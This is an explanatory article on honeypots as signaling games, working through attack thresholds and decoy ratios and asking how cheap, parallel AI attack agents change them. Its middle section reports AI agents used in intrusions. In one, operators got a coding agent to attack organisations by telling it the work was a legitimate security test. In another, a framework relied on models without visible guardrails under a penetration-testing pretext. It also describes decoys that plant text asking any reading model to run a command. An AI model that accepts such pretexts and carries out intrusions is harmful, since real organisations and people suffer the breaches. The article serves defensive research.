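# Honeypot signaling games when the attackers are cheap, parallel AI agents

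## Honeypots, signaling games and AI attackers

A honeypot is a monitored decoy machine or service that has no legitimate use and exists to be attacked. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s. Some only imitate a login prompt, while others are complete working systems, which fool more intruders but cost more to run and contain. A honeytoken, or canary, is a piece of decoy data, such as a fake password, file or database record, that raises an alarm when anyone uses it.

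Game theorists model the honeypot as a signaling game. The defender knows which systems are real and controls how they look, while the attacker must choose what to attack based only on what it sees. The classic versions assume that every attack takes effort and every mistake harms the attacker. That assumption is now doubtful because attackers use AI agents that cost little, run in large numbers and get much of their information from written instructions. Whether decoys still work against such agents depends partly on what the defender uses them for.

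### What decoys are for

A honeypot is useful because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it, so its records contain little besides the activity of intruders. On an ordinary company server, an intruder's actions are mixed in with legitimate logins and file transfers. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), describes separating the two as slow and labor-intensive.

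An employee may reach a honeypot by accident after mistyping an address, and so may the company's own security scanner when it sweeps the whole network. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how often this happens in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. They protected web applications with fake pages and honeytokens, and after each of 117 attack runs they sent a harmless link-following crawler through the site. Their software never classed the crawler as an attacker, but it marked it as suspect twice, both times because of broken links on the same application. Real users might set off more false alarms because they log in, search and upload files, which the crawler did not do.

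The meaning of a contact also depends on where the honeypot is. Automated scanners try addresses all over the open internet, so a contact with a public honeypot is hostile, but defenders learn little from it about who is behind it. A contact with a honeypot inside a company's network usually means someone has already got past the outer defenses.

A decoy can do four things for its owner:

- It can **detect**, when contact with it reveals an intruder whom the defender would otherwise have missed.
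- It can **divert**, when the attacker spends on the decoy an attack that would have hit a real system.
- It can **delay**, when the attacker loses time inside the decoy or in checking whether a system is one.
- It can **deter**, when the attacker knows that decoys may be present and for that reason does not attack.

Diversion is easiest to see when the attack works. Roh and colleagues moved every client that their software identified as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Without decoys, an AI attacker broke into the real application on 20 of 40 test tasks. With decoys, it never broke into the real application in 31 valid runs, although its attack succeeded on the copy in 14 of them. Bridges and colleagues point out that honeypots can also delay an attacker who never touches one, because somebody with a valuable secret technique has reason to check that the target is real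 before using it, and to try less valuable, well-known attacks first.

These aims conflict. Detection and diversion work only if the attacker touches a decoy, so the defender wants decoys that pass for real systems and an attacker who suspects nothing. To deter an attacker, however, the defender must make it believe that there are decoys. A company that announces that half its servers are traps may prevent some attacks, but it will learn nothing about the attackers it deterred. A defender can compromise by leaving the attacker unsure which systems, or how many, are traps. This strategy, deterrence by ambiguity, works only on an attacker with something to lose from a wrong guess.

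### A signaling game with ten servers

Suppose that a company runs ten servers, of which six are real and four are honeypots. The honeypot share, h, is then 0.4. Each server has a type (real or honeypot) that the defender knows and the attacker does not. Each server also sends a signal, meaning any feature that the attacker can observe before deciding whether to attack. Here the signal is whether the server looks busy or idle. Real servers look busy because people use them. A honeypot looks idle unless the defender pays to simulate traffic. (Defenders can also disguise real systems as honeypots, which this example leaves out.)

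Before looking, the attacker believes that any given server is a honeypot with probability h. After seeing the signal it revises that belief by Bayes' rule, which divides the chance of a honeypot that sends this signal by the chance of any server that sends it. If the defender makes a fraction q of the honeypots look busy, then

P(honeypot | busy) = hq / (hq + 1 − h).

If half of the four honeypots look busy, two of the eight busy servers are honeypots, so the probability that a busy server is a honeypot is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An idle server is certainly a honeypot.

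The attacker's payoff is 80 for attacking a real server, −80 for attacking a honeypot and 0 for leaving a server alone, so it attacks whenever it thinks a server is more likely to be real than a honeypot. The defender gains 10 each time the attacker hits a honeypot and loses 2 for each honeypot it makes look busy. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither player can gain by changing strategy and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Applying the rule to a signal that no server ever sends would mean dividing by zero, so the modeler has to specify the attacker's belief after such a signal separately.

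With four honeypots among the ten servers, the defender makes all of them look busy. The attacker learns nothing from the signal, so its belief that any given server is a honeypot stays at 0.4. Attacking a server is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 80 = 16 on average, so it attacks. Each honeypot earns the defender 10 − 2 = 8. An idle honeypot would earn nothing, provided the attacker would assume that an idle server is a trap. Neither player gains by changing strategy, so this is a pooling equilibrium, in which real systems and honeypots send the same signal.

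If convincing traffic cost 12 per honeypot instead of 2, the disguise would cost the defender more than a hit on the honeypot is worth. The defender would leave the honeypots idle, and the attacker would attack only the six real servers. In this separating equilibrium, each server's signal reveals its type. Such signals stay honest only as long as imitation costs more than it brings in.

Suppose finally that traffic costs 2 again but six of the ten servers are honeypots. If all six looked busy, the attacker would believe that a busy server is a honeypot with probability 0.6 and would stay away, so the defender would gain nothing from the traffic. If all six looked idle, the attacker would attack every busy server, and the defender would gain by making a honeypot look busy. The defender therefore makes each honeypot look busy with probability two thirds, which lowers the attacker's belief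 to 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. The attacker is then indifferent between attacking and staying away, and attacks a busy server one time in five. At that rate a busy honeypot earns the defender 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, which equals the cost of its traffic. Since both players randomize, this is a mixed equilibrium.

In the mixed equilibrium, the decoys prevent four in five attacks on each real server because the attacker would lose 80 on a wrong guess. An attacker that would lose only 2 would attack every busy server, even if six of the ten were traps.

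### AI attackers in use

An AI attacker combines a language model with tools, a harness and instructions. The model reads text and proposes the next step. The tools let it run commands, send requests and read files. The harness is an ordinary program around the model that carries out the steps, feeds back the results, keeps notes and can start more copies of the agent. The instructions come from the operator, the person or group that launches the agent. They set the agent's goal and much of what it assumes about its surroundings.

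AI attackers were rare when researchers first looked for them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes one of the earliest internet honeypots built to detect them, which began running in 2024. The decoy servers contained text asking any language model that read it to enter a particular meaningless command. A simple script would ignore the request, and a person who complied would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which 8, about one in a million, came from potential AI agents.

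Even that small count is uncertain. Reworr and Volkov describe one session that passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the attacker obeyed the planted text but often paused for more than ten seconds, which suggests the attacker was human. The method would also miss an agent that ignored the planted text, and it was used only on public servers of one kind.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a much larger case. A group it calls GTG-1002, which it judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the coding agent Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at a few decision points. The operators had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

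By the summer of 2026 attackers no longer had to build their own harness. In July a developer under the account name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the operator describes a goal in ordinary language and a team of agents turns it into commands with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones. Attackers have mostly chosen Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, relatively low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the operator presents the work as a penetration test.

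Criminals and spies were misusing ARTEX by August. One campaign against South Korean financial institutions took the personal information of about 67,000 people. In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked the framework to the group Storm-0940 and to a breach at ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. The breach opened a way into customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the group is aligned with the Chinese government. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization, but most of its attempts failed.

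The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but copies and a commercial version remained available, and by early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. Later that month, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused it. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in the framework. ARTEX does nothing to hide by default, and its most reliable sign is that it sends a wide variety of requests in a short time and moves on at machine speed.

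ARTEX is not the only such tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who built a comparable system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The FBI's December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, gives ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks.

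### Three attackers compared

AI attackers differ from the attackers in the classic models in their cost, their number and the source of their beliefs. Once a harness exists, each additional attack costs little more than the computing time, and operators can run many agents in parallel. Microsoft's October report, which Greig quotes, noted that agents work around the clock and "attempt multiple breach paths simultaneously". Agents that share notes can learn from one another's mistakes, whereas the attacker in the ten-server game works alone.

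A less obvious difference is in the attacker's starting beliefs. The attacker in the ten-server game knows the true share of honeypots, while an AI agent's beliefs come from its training and its operator's instructions. GTG-1002's operators gave their model a false account of the whole situation. Roh and colleagues told the agents in their experiments to be skeptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but not whether a honeypot was present. The defender can write to the agent too, as Reworr and Volkov did, because an agent reads what it finds on the systems it enters.

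Contact with a honeypot may expose the operator's methods, servers or identity, and using an AI agent to carry out the attack does not reduce these losses. Microsoft tied the ConnectWise breach to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses with ones it had seen in its own investigations. This section therefore separates the attack cost c, which the attacker incurs in every attack, from the honeypot penalty f, the extra loss when the target turns out to be a honeypot. The running example uses three attackers, and for each of them a real system has the target value v = 100.

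| Attacker | Attack cost (c) | Honeypot penalty (f) | Gain from a real system (v − c) | Loss from a honeypot (c + f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 20 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Traceable agent | 1 | 60 | 99 | 61 |
| Disposable agent | 1 | 1 | 99 | 2 |

The skilled human is the attacker from the ten-server game. The traceable agent costs almost nothing to run, but its operator has something to protect, such as a secret technique or a hidden identity. The disposable agent might be a downloaded framework running on a throwaway account. If it attacks a honeypot, its operator loses a session and starts another. The numbers are illustrative. The traceable agent differs from the skilled human only in its lower attack cost, and the disposable agent differs from the traceable agent only in its lower penalty, so the effects of cost and penalty can be separated. The attack cost, the penalty and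 the target value determine each attacker's attack threshold, which is the believed probability of a honeypot above which the attacker does better not to attack.

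## The basic game between defender and attacker

Several signaling models of honeypots build on Carroll and Grosu's *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (2011). In their game, the defender can disguise a honeypot as a real system or a real system as a honeypot. Pawlick and Zhu's *Deception by Design* (2015) keeps the basic structure but removes the attacker's option to test a system before deciding, which leaves a game small enough to solve by hand.

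At the start of the game, each system becomes a honeypot with probability h, the honeypot share. The defender then labels the system "real" or "honeypot", and the attacker either attacks or withdraws. The label is the signal, and it stands for anything the defender can change about the system's appearance, such as its name, software or traffic. Unlike the simulated traffic in the ten-server game, a label does not itself reduce the defender's payoff, and the defender can also put a false label on a real system.

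### Payoffs and the attack threshold

The attacker's payoffs depend on the target value v, the attack cost c and the honeypot penalty f. The defender loses heavily when the attacker compromises a real system. It gains a little when the attacker leaves a real system alone, and it also gains when the attacker hits a honeypot, because it can watch the attacker. The table below compares the skilled human from the running example with the sample attacker and defender that Pawlick and Zhu use. All numbers are illustrative.

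| System | Attacker's choice | Attacker's payoff | Skilled human | Sample attacker | Sample defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Attack | v − c | 80 | 15 | −10 |
| Real | Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Honeypot | Attack | −c − f | −80 | −22 | 5 |
| Honeypot | Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the attacker assigns to a honeypot after seeing the label. An attack gains v − c with probability 1 − p and loses c + f with probability p, so on average it is worth

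(1 − p)(v − c) − p(c + f) = (1 − p)v − c − pf.

Withdrawing is worth 0. The attacker therefore attacks as long as this expression is positive, which means as long as v − c is greater than p(v + f). Dividing by v + f gives the attack threshold:

p* = (v − c) / (v + f).

The attacker attacks if it believes the probability that a server is a honeypot is below p*, withdraws if that probability is above p*, and is indifferent at exactly p*. For the skilled human, p* is 80/160, or 0.50, so that attacker attacks when a server is more likely to be real than not. For the sample attacker, p* is 15/37, or about 0.41.

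The threshold rises with the value of the target and falls with the attack cost and the penalty. Adding 1 to the skilled human's attack cost lowers the threshold about twice as much as adding 1 to the penalty, because an attacker at the threshold expects to incur the attack cost every time but the penalty only half the time.

### Why labels tell the attacker nothing

If the defender labels every system truthfully, the attacker will attack the systems labeled "real" and avoid the others. But the defender can then do better by lying. If it relabels a real system "honeypot", the attacker avoids that system and the sample defender's payoff rises from −10 to 1. If it relabels a honeypot "real", the attacker attacks it and the payoff rises from 0 to 5. Reversing all the labels doesn't help either, because in equilibrium the attacker knows the defender's strategy and would attack the systems labeled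 "honeypot". The game therefore has no separating equilibrium.

This result depends on labels having no cost to the defender. Çeker, Zhuang and colleagues (2016), in *Deception-Based Game Theoretical Approach to Mitigate DoS Attacks*, studied a similar game in which disguises do have a cost. Their game is about denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until legitimate users cannot reach it. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, point out that separating equilibria then appear for some values of the costs. The ten-server game had a separating equilibrium when convincing traffic cost 12 and a hit on a honeypot earned only 10.

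When labels are free, the defender can pool by giving every system the same label, and any label will do. The attacker's belief p then stays at the honeypot share h. The attacker will target every system if h is below p* and none if h is above p*.

A pooling equilibrium also needs an assumption about how the attacker would respond to the label that the defender never uses. Suppose every system is labeled "real" and h is high enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker would attack a system labeled "honeypot", the defender would put that label on its honeypots to draw attacks, and the equilibrium would not hold. The attacker must therefore think that a system with the unexpected label is also too likely to be a trap. When h is low and the attacker attacks everything, it must be willing to attack a system with the unexpected label too, or the defender would use that label to protect its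 real systems.

### How many decoys deter an attacker

A network with honeypot share h has h/(1 − h) honeypots for each real system. Pooling deters every attack when h is above p*, so the number of decoys per real system must exceed

p* / (1 − p*) = (v − c) / (c + f).

An attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away when the ratio of honeypots to real systems equals its gain from a real system divided by its loss from a honeypot. For the skilled human, this ratio is 80/80, or 1, so a company with six real servers would need six honeypots to make this attacker indifferent and a seventh to keep it away. For the sample attacker, the ratio is 15/22, or about two honeypots for every three real systems.

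The number of honeypots needed changes quickly with the value of a real server and the penalty for hitting a honeypot. If each real server were worth 200 to the skilled human instead of 100, the ratio would rise to 180/80, or 2.25, and the company would need 14 honeypots. If the value stayed at 100 but the penalty doubled to 120, the ratio would fall to 80/140, or about 0.57, and four honeypots would be enough to deter an attacker that attacks all ten servers at the original penalty. A defender can therefore use fewer honeypots if it can raise the penalty, for instance by exposing the attacker's methods.

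Near the threshold, a small increase in the share of honeypots can make the attacker withdraw. Pawlick and Zhu compare a network in which 40 percent of systems are honeypots with one in which 41 percent are. At 40 percent, the sample attacker attacks everything, and the defender's average payoff per system is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4. At 41 percent, the attacker withdraws and the average rises to 0.59, because the defender gains 1 from each real system left alone and nothing from an idle honeypot. Raising the share further lowers that average, so the best share is just above the threshold. A company that cannot change its number of real servers has a simpler reason to stop there, since extra honeypots cost money to run and add no deterrence once the attacker has withdrawn.

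A share just above the threshold deters the attacker only weakly, though, because attacking there loses it almost nothing. Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious attacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one. A small error in the defender's estimates can also make deterrence fail. If the defender sets h at 0.51 because it thinks the skilled human values a server at 100, but the true value is 110, the threshold is about 0.53 and the attacker attacks every system. A careful defender would therefore set h some margin above the estimated threshold.

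The defender may also prefer not to deter attacks at all. With h just below the threshold, the attacker attacks every honeypot, and the sample defender gains 5 each time. If each observed attack were worth more than about 16 to the defender, the value of what it learned would exceed the damage to its real systems, and it would do better just below the threshold than just above it. Researchers who run honeypots to study attackers are in roughly this position, except that they have few real systems to lose.

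### When the players randomize

When labels are free, the defender has little reason to be partly honest. If one label drew fewer attacks than the other, the defender would put it on all its real systems and put the other on all its honeypots, and the labels would then reveal every system's type. The labels can therefore carry information only if that information doesn't change how often the attacker attacks. Pawlick and colleagues explain that, in the full model, Carroll and Grosu also found hybrid equilibria, in which the defender has reason to reveal part of the truth.

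Randomizing becomes more important when a disguise costs something and real systems cannot change how they look, as in the ten-server game. When six of those ten servers were honeypots, the defender made each honeypot look busy with probability q = 2/3. The general rule is that the defender chooses q so that

hq / (1 − h) = (v − c) / (c + f).

The left side is the number of busy honeypots per real server. The right side is the same ratio as before, so against the skilled human the defender keeps one busy honeypot per real server on average. If the defender bought more honeypots, it would leave more of them idle.

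The attack rate on busy servers equals the cost of a honeypot's traffic divided by the defender's gain from a hit. In the ten-server game, this was 2/10. As long as h is above p*, neither the attacker's cost nor its penalty affects the rate. Attacks never stop completely, because if they did, the defender would switch off the honeypots' traffic and busy servers would be safe to attack again.

A defender can escape this cycle if it can commit to a policy in advance and prove it. Suppose that the company used a script that kept all six honeypots busy, at a total cost of 12, and that the attacker could verify this. The probability that a busy server was a honeypot would be 0.6, and the skilled human would avoid every busy server. This would be a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other observes and responds. Pawlick and colleagues note that security models often make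 the defender the first mover. In the signaling game, the attacker cannot see the defender's policy, so keeping to an expensive one would not change the attacker's behavior.

### The best share when real systems cannot pretend

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves a more realistic version of the game for networks that control physical equipment, such as power systems and factories. A real machine in such a network is busy when its work requires it, so the defender can choose only how busy the honeypots look. Unlike in the ten-server game, some real machines look idle. Busy machines are also more valuable targets, and busy honeypots reveal more about the attacker.

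In one of their worked examples, half of the real machines look busy. The attacker nets 30 from a busy real machine and 10 from an idle one, but loses 110 on a busy honeypot and 20 on an idle one. The defender pays 80 to make a honeypot look busy and gains 100 if the attacker hits it. The game has three equilibrium regimes, depending on the honeypot share:

| Honeypot share | Attacks on busy-looking machines | Attacks on idle-looking machines |
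|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | All | All |
| 12% to 28% | 90% | All |
| Above 28% | 80% | None |

The two boundaries follow from the gain-to-loss ratio. Protecting a busy real machine takes 30/110, or about 0.27, honeypots, and protecting an idle one takes 10/20, or 0.5. Since half of the real machines are busy, protecting only those takes about 0.14 honeypots per real machine, which makes honeypots 12 percent of all machines. Protecting every real machine takes about 0.39 per real machine, or 28 percent of all machines.

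Even above 28 percent, the attacker attacks four in five busy-looking machines. As in the ten-server game, the attack rate equals the cost of the disguise divided by the gain from a hit, here 80/100. Cheaper disguises would protect busy machines much better.

Xu and colleagues proved that the best share always lies at one of the two boundaries. Below the upper boundary, each honeypot brings in more than it costs, so the defender should keep adding them within either of the lower two regimes. Above it, each honeypot loses its upkeep of 5 on average, so the defender should use the fewest that keep it in that regime. In the example, the best share is just above 28 percent, where the defender loses about 18 per real machine, compared with 30 without honeypots. If at least 79 percent of the real machines look busy, however, the defender does better just below the lower boundary, where the attacker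 attacks everything. With more honeypots, too many of the defender's machines would still face the 80 percent attack rate for the extra honeypots to be worth their upkeep.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether players who start out ignorant would reach these equilibria. They used fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player assumes its opponent will keep choosing each action as often as it has so far, and picks the best reply. In each round, a new machine is drawn at random, and the defender picks its signal if it is a honeypot. The attacker knows the share of honeypots and how often real machines look busy, so it can infer how often honeypots look busy from the overall share of machines that do.

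Play converges to the equilibrium whenever the defender sets the share slightly to one side of the best boundary, except at one value of the real machines' activity. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds with a share of about 29 percent, the attacker's behavior settled near the predicted rates after roughly 10,000 rounds. No human intruder gets that many attempts at one network, but a large group of agents that pooled their results might.

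### Servers of unequal value

In the games so far, the attacker judges each system separately. Garg and Grosu (2007), in *Deception in Honeynets*, had earlier modeled a whole network containing honeypots. The defender assigns network addresses to real servers and honeypots, and wants the attacker to choose a honeypot's address. Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, explain the game's simple solution. The defender's best strategy is to place the honeypots at random, because if it favored the lowest addresses, the attacker would choose higher ones. The attacker then can't tell which addresses are more likely to be honeypots, and can only choose at random too.

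Píbil and colleagues made the problem harder by giving the servers different values, since a customer database is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary desktop computer. The defender decides how valuable each honeypot should look. The attacker sees the apparent values and knows how many servers are honeypots, but not which ones, and attacks one server. Suppose the two real servers are worth 4 and 3, and the defender makes its only honeypot look worth 5. A naive attacker attacks the 5. A more sophisticated one may decide that the 5 is "too good to be true" and attack the 4.

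The attacker can also guarantee itself a minimum average payoff by picking one of the three servers at random. In the worst case, the honeypot is the server worth 5, and the average payoff is (0 + 4 + 3)/3, or about 2.3. The attacker should never attack a server worth less than this, so a honeypot that looks less valuable doesn't help the defender. If the honeypot always looks like the best target, the attacker can identify it.

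Píbil and colleagues computed the best strategies for a network of five real servers with values from 1 to 4 and up to five honeypots. The defender should randomize the honeypots' apparent values, choosing mostly high values but sometimes lower ones. Under this strategy, the attacker's expected gain kept falling as the defender added honeypots. When the defender instead made every honeypot look as valuable as possible, those after the first added almost no benefit. With five honeypots and the best strategy, an attacker that chose at random did almost as well as the best possible attacker, so the apparent values were nearly useless for picking a target. The best mix of values changed little with the number of honeypots.

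In their formal game, unlike in Carroll and Grosu's, an attacker that hits a honeypot gains nothing and loses nothing, a difference that matters for AI attackers. With c and f both equal to 0, the attack threshold is 1, so no number of honeypots would deter this attacker. Honeypots can still help the defender by diverting the attack from a real server, at least while the attacker can attack only once.

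### Assumptions that AI attackers strain

Most of these models assume a single attacker without saying so, but Çeker and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. Denial-of-service attacks typically come from many machines at once, so they suppose that one person directs them all, and they leave out cases with several independent groups. The basic game also carries nothing over from one attack to the next. The attacker makes a decision about one system, collects the payoff, and the game ends. If a hundred agents share what they find, the belief behind the hundredth attack may have little to do with the proportion of honeypots that the first agent faced.

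To calculate p* and the number of decoys it needs, the defender must also know the attacker's payoffs, which depend on v, c and f. Çeker and colleagues criticize earlier models for requiring all such values in advance, and estimate theirs from published measurements of processing costs during attacks. Such estimates are easier to make for a denial-of-service attack, where both sides mainly spend computing power, than for an intrusion whose cost depends on the attacker. The same network may face both skilled humans and disposable agents, and a honeypot share that deters one may not deter the other. Pawlick and Zhu suggest modeling several types of attacker as a next step.

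Deterrence also requires that the attacker lose something by attacking a honeypot. In the formula for p*, only the attack cost and the penalty keep the threshold below 1. The skilled human withdraws once the chance of a honeypot passes 0.50, the traceable agent at about 0.62, and the disposable agent at about 0.98.

Çeker and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows the true share of honeypots in advance and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. An AI agent may not weigh evidence as the rule requires, and even one that did could go wrong if it started from a false belief. Suppose its operator tells it that the network contains no honeypots, and it takes this as certain. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so the agent would attack a network of nine honeypots and one real server as readily as a network with no honeypots. If the operator had instead convinced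 it that every machine was a honeypot, it would avoid both networks.

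## Real systems disguised as honeypots

In most of the games so far, the defender disguises honeypots as real systems. A defender can also make a real system look like a honeypot so that attackers leave it alone. Rowe, Duong and Custy proposed this tactic in *Fake Honeypots* (2006) and compared it to vaccination, because it should make attacks shorter and milder without stopping all of them.

Rowe and colleagues argued that attackers avoid honeypots because a honeypot exposes their methods and its owner usually stops them from using it to break into other machines. A fake honeypot should therefore work best against skilled attackers, who know what honeypots look like and have the most to lose. The researchers also warned that the tactic would fail if it became widespread, and recommended it for occasional use on critical systems.

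### What to plant

Attackers at the time could recognize a honeypot by traces such as the names of known honeypot tools, default settings of the virtual-machine software VMware, and remnants in memory of Sebek, a program that secretly recorded an intruder's keystrokes. Rowe and colleagues proposed copying these traces onto real systems. They also suggested delaying the responses to many commands to imitate the slowdown that hidden monitoring causes.

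An attacker who doesn't know these traces may still notice that a machine seems unused. A defender can create this impression by moving ordinary files elsewhere, so that directories look empty and too many of the remaining files are system files. File names can also be suspiciously similar in length, and modification dates can be old and close together. Rowe and colleagues advised against overdoing this, since an attacker who notices the manipulation may resist it.

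### When an attacker gives up

In the basic game, an attacker that withdraws gets nothing. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) instead assumes that the attacker moves on to another computer of equal value. In the paper's example, finding and compromising a computer takes 31 minutes, and a compromised honeypot is worth a fifth as much as a compromised real system. If the attacker thinks the current machine is equally likely to be either, its expected value is 0.6 times that of a real system. The attacker should then spend at most 0.6 × 31 = 18.6 more minutes on it, or slightly less if it counts the harm from being watched.

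An attacker should therefore leave if clues in the first 12 minutes raise its estimated probability of being in a honeypot to one half. An attacker that is certain it has found a honeypot should leave unless it can finish in about six minutes. This reasoning applies to someone collecting machines for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but less to someone who wants one company's customer database and cannot get it elsewhere.

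The attacker could also check whether an apparent honeypot is a fake. In the same example, if one machine in ten is a fake honeypot, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 26 seconds. Rowe and colleagues expected a reliable test to take much longer. They concluded that fake honeypots are useful when they make up 10 percent or less of all machines, but that attackers would find testing worthwhile at 50 percent or more.

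Automated attacks were not a major concern in early research on fake honeypots, because the scripts of the time were so rigid that an unexpected request for confirmation could stop them. An AI agent can respond to such a request, but it can also notice signs of a honeypot that a script would have ignored, so a fake honeypot might scare it away.

### Early tests

Rowe and colleagues first tested whether people notice subtle signs of deception. They showed 14 students and staff pairs of texts, one genuine and one altered, and asked which was real. The participants chose correctly 64 percent of the time for passages from a technical document, which was clearly better than guessing, and 54 percent of the time for lists of file directories, which could have been luck. Rowe and colleagues expected real attackers to do better because attackers are more suspicious, but did not test this.

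They then connected two honeypots to the internet without a firewall and gradually made them more obvious. In the second half of a 42-day test, alerts involving NetBIOS, a Windows networking service, fell from 46,078 to 29,484. Alerts for many other kinds of attack also fell, but scanning alerts rose from 32 to 89. When the researchers extended the test to 46 weeks, attacks generally continued to decline.

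The clues may not have caused the decline, since attackers may lose interest in a new machine after a few weeks. Rowe and colleagues advertised the honeypots' addresses on blogs at the start and again in week 41, and attacks rose less the second time. They tried to use their school's network as a comparison, but it attracted different attacks. They called the results inconclusive. The machines were also honeypots that had become easier to recognize, so the experiment didn't test the disguise on a real system.

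### Disguises in both directions

Çeker and colleagues' game about denial-of-service attacks included both honeypots disguised as normal servers and normal servers disguised as honeypots. To pass for a honeypot, a normal server acts as if it were slowing down and the attack had already succeeded. Even if the software is free, this disguise may also slow the server for legitimate users.

In the numerical results, disguising real systems as honeypots is not worthwhile when the attacker can send traffic at less than about half the rate the defender can serve. Against stronger attackers, the defender often does best by making every system look like a honeypot. If 90 percent of systems are honeypots, the attacker always retreats from a network disguised this way. If 90 percent are real, even a system that looks like a honeypot is probably real, so the attacker attacks under a wider range of conditions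 than in the main example.

### How many real systems the disguise can protect

A defender may want to disguise only some of its real systems. Suppose that a fraction a of honeypots and a fraction s of real systems show a warning sign, meaning any feature that attackers associate with honeypots. If the attacker knows these fractions, Bayes' rule gives its belief after seeing the sign:

P(honeypot | sign) = ha / (ha + (1 − h)s).

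The sign deters the attacker only if this probability is at least p*, the attack threshold. (The calculation assumes that an attacker at exactly p* stays away.) Solving for s gives the largest fraction of real systems that the defender can disguise:

s ≤ ha(1 − p*) / ((1 − h)p*).

For each honeypot that shows the sign, the defender can disguise at most (1 − p*)/p* real systems. This ratio equals (c + f)/(v − c), the attacker's loss from a honeypot divided by its gain from a real system.

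In an example network of 1,000 systems, 200 are honeypots and 800 are real, so h = 0.2. If 80 percent of the honeypots show the sign, then a = 0.8 and 160 honeypots show it. The table shows how many real systems the defender can also give the sign before each attacker in the running example starts to attack.

| Attacker | Loss divided by gain | Real systems the sign can protect | Share of real systems (s) |
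|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 80/80 = 1 | 160 | 20% |
| Traceable agent | 61/99 ≈ 0.62 | 98 | About 12% |
| Disposable agent | 2/99 ≈ 0.02 | 3 | 0.4% |

Each real system disguised as a honeypot makes the sign less reliable. If no real system shows the sign, every system that does is a honeypot. With 160 disguised real systems, a system showing the sign is equally likely to be real or a honeypot, which is just enough risk to deter the skilled human. If the defender disguises one more, the skilled human will attack all 321 systems that show the sign, including the 160 real ones that were safe before. The disposable agent loses so little on a honeypot that at least 98 percent of the systems showing the sign must be honeypots to deter it. Disguising a fourth real system brings the share below that threshold.

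Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Game Theoretic Analysis for the Feature of Mimicry Honeypot*, compare fake honeypots to Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species copies the warning colors of a dangerous one. They note that mimicry works in nature when the dangerous species is more common than its imitators. Under the formula, real honeypots must also outnumber fake ones to deter the skilled human, whose gain and loss are equal. Deterring an attacker with less to lose requires a larger majority of real honeypots.

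The sign lets the defender protect some real systems with fewer honeypots than it would need to protect all of them. A honeypot share of 0.2 is below the threshold of all three attackers, so if every system looked the same, they would attack everything. The sign protects only the real systems that show it. In the example with 160 disguised systems, 40 honeypots and the other 640 real systems show no sign. Only 6 percent of these are honeypots, so all three attackers would attack them.

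A defender would naturally disguise its most valuable systems, but if the attacker expects this, the defender can protect fewer of them. If each disguised system were worth 200 to the skilled human instead of 100, the defender could protect only 71. It could protect more by putting the sign on all 200 honeypots, but attackers would then avoid every honeypot, so the defender would detect nobody. If every honeypot and every real system shows the sign, a and s are both 1 and the condition becomes h ≥ p*, as in the pooling equilibrium of the basic game.

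### Whether the defender can keep to the limit

The calculation closely resembles one in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), an economics paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible from a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. If 30 percent of defendants are guilty, the best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then knows that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough to convict. Likewise, if a defender has a honeypot share of 0.3 and puts the sign on every honeypot, it can disguise three in seven of its real systems against the skilled human.

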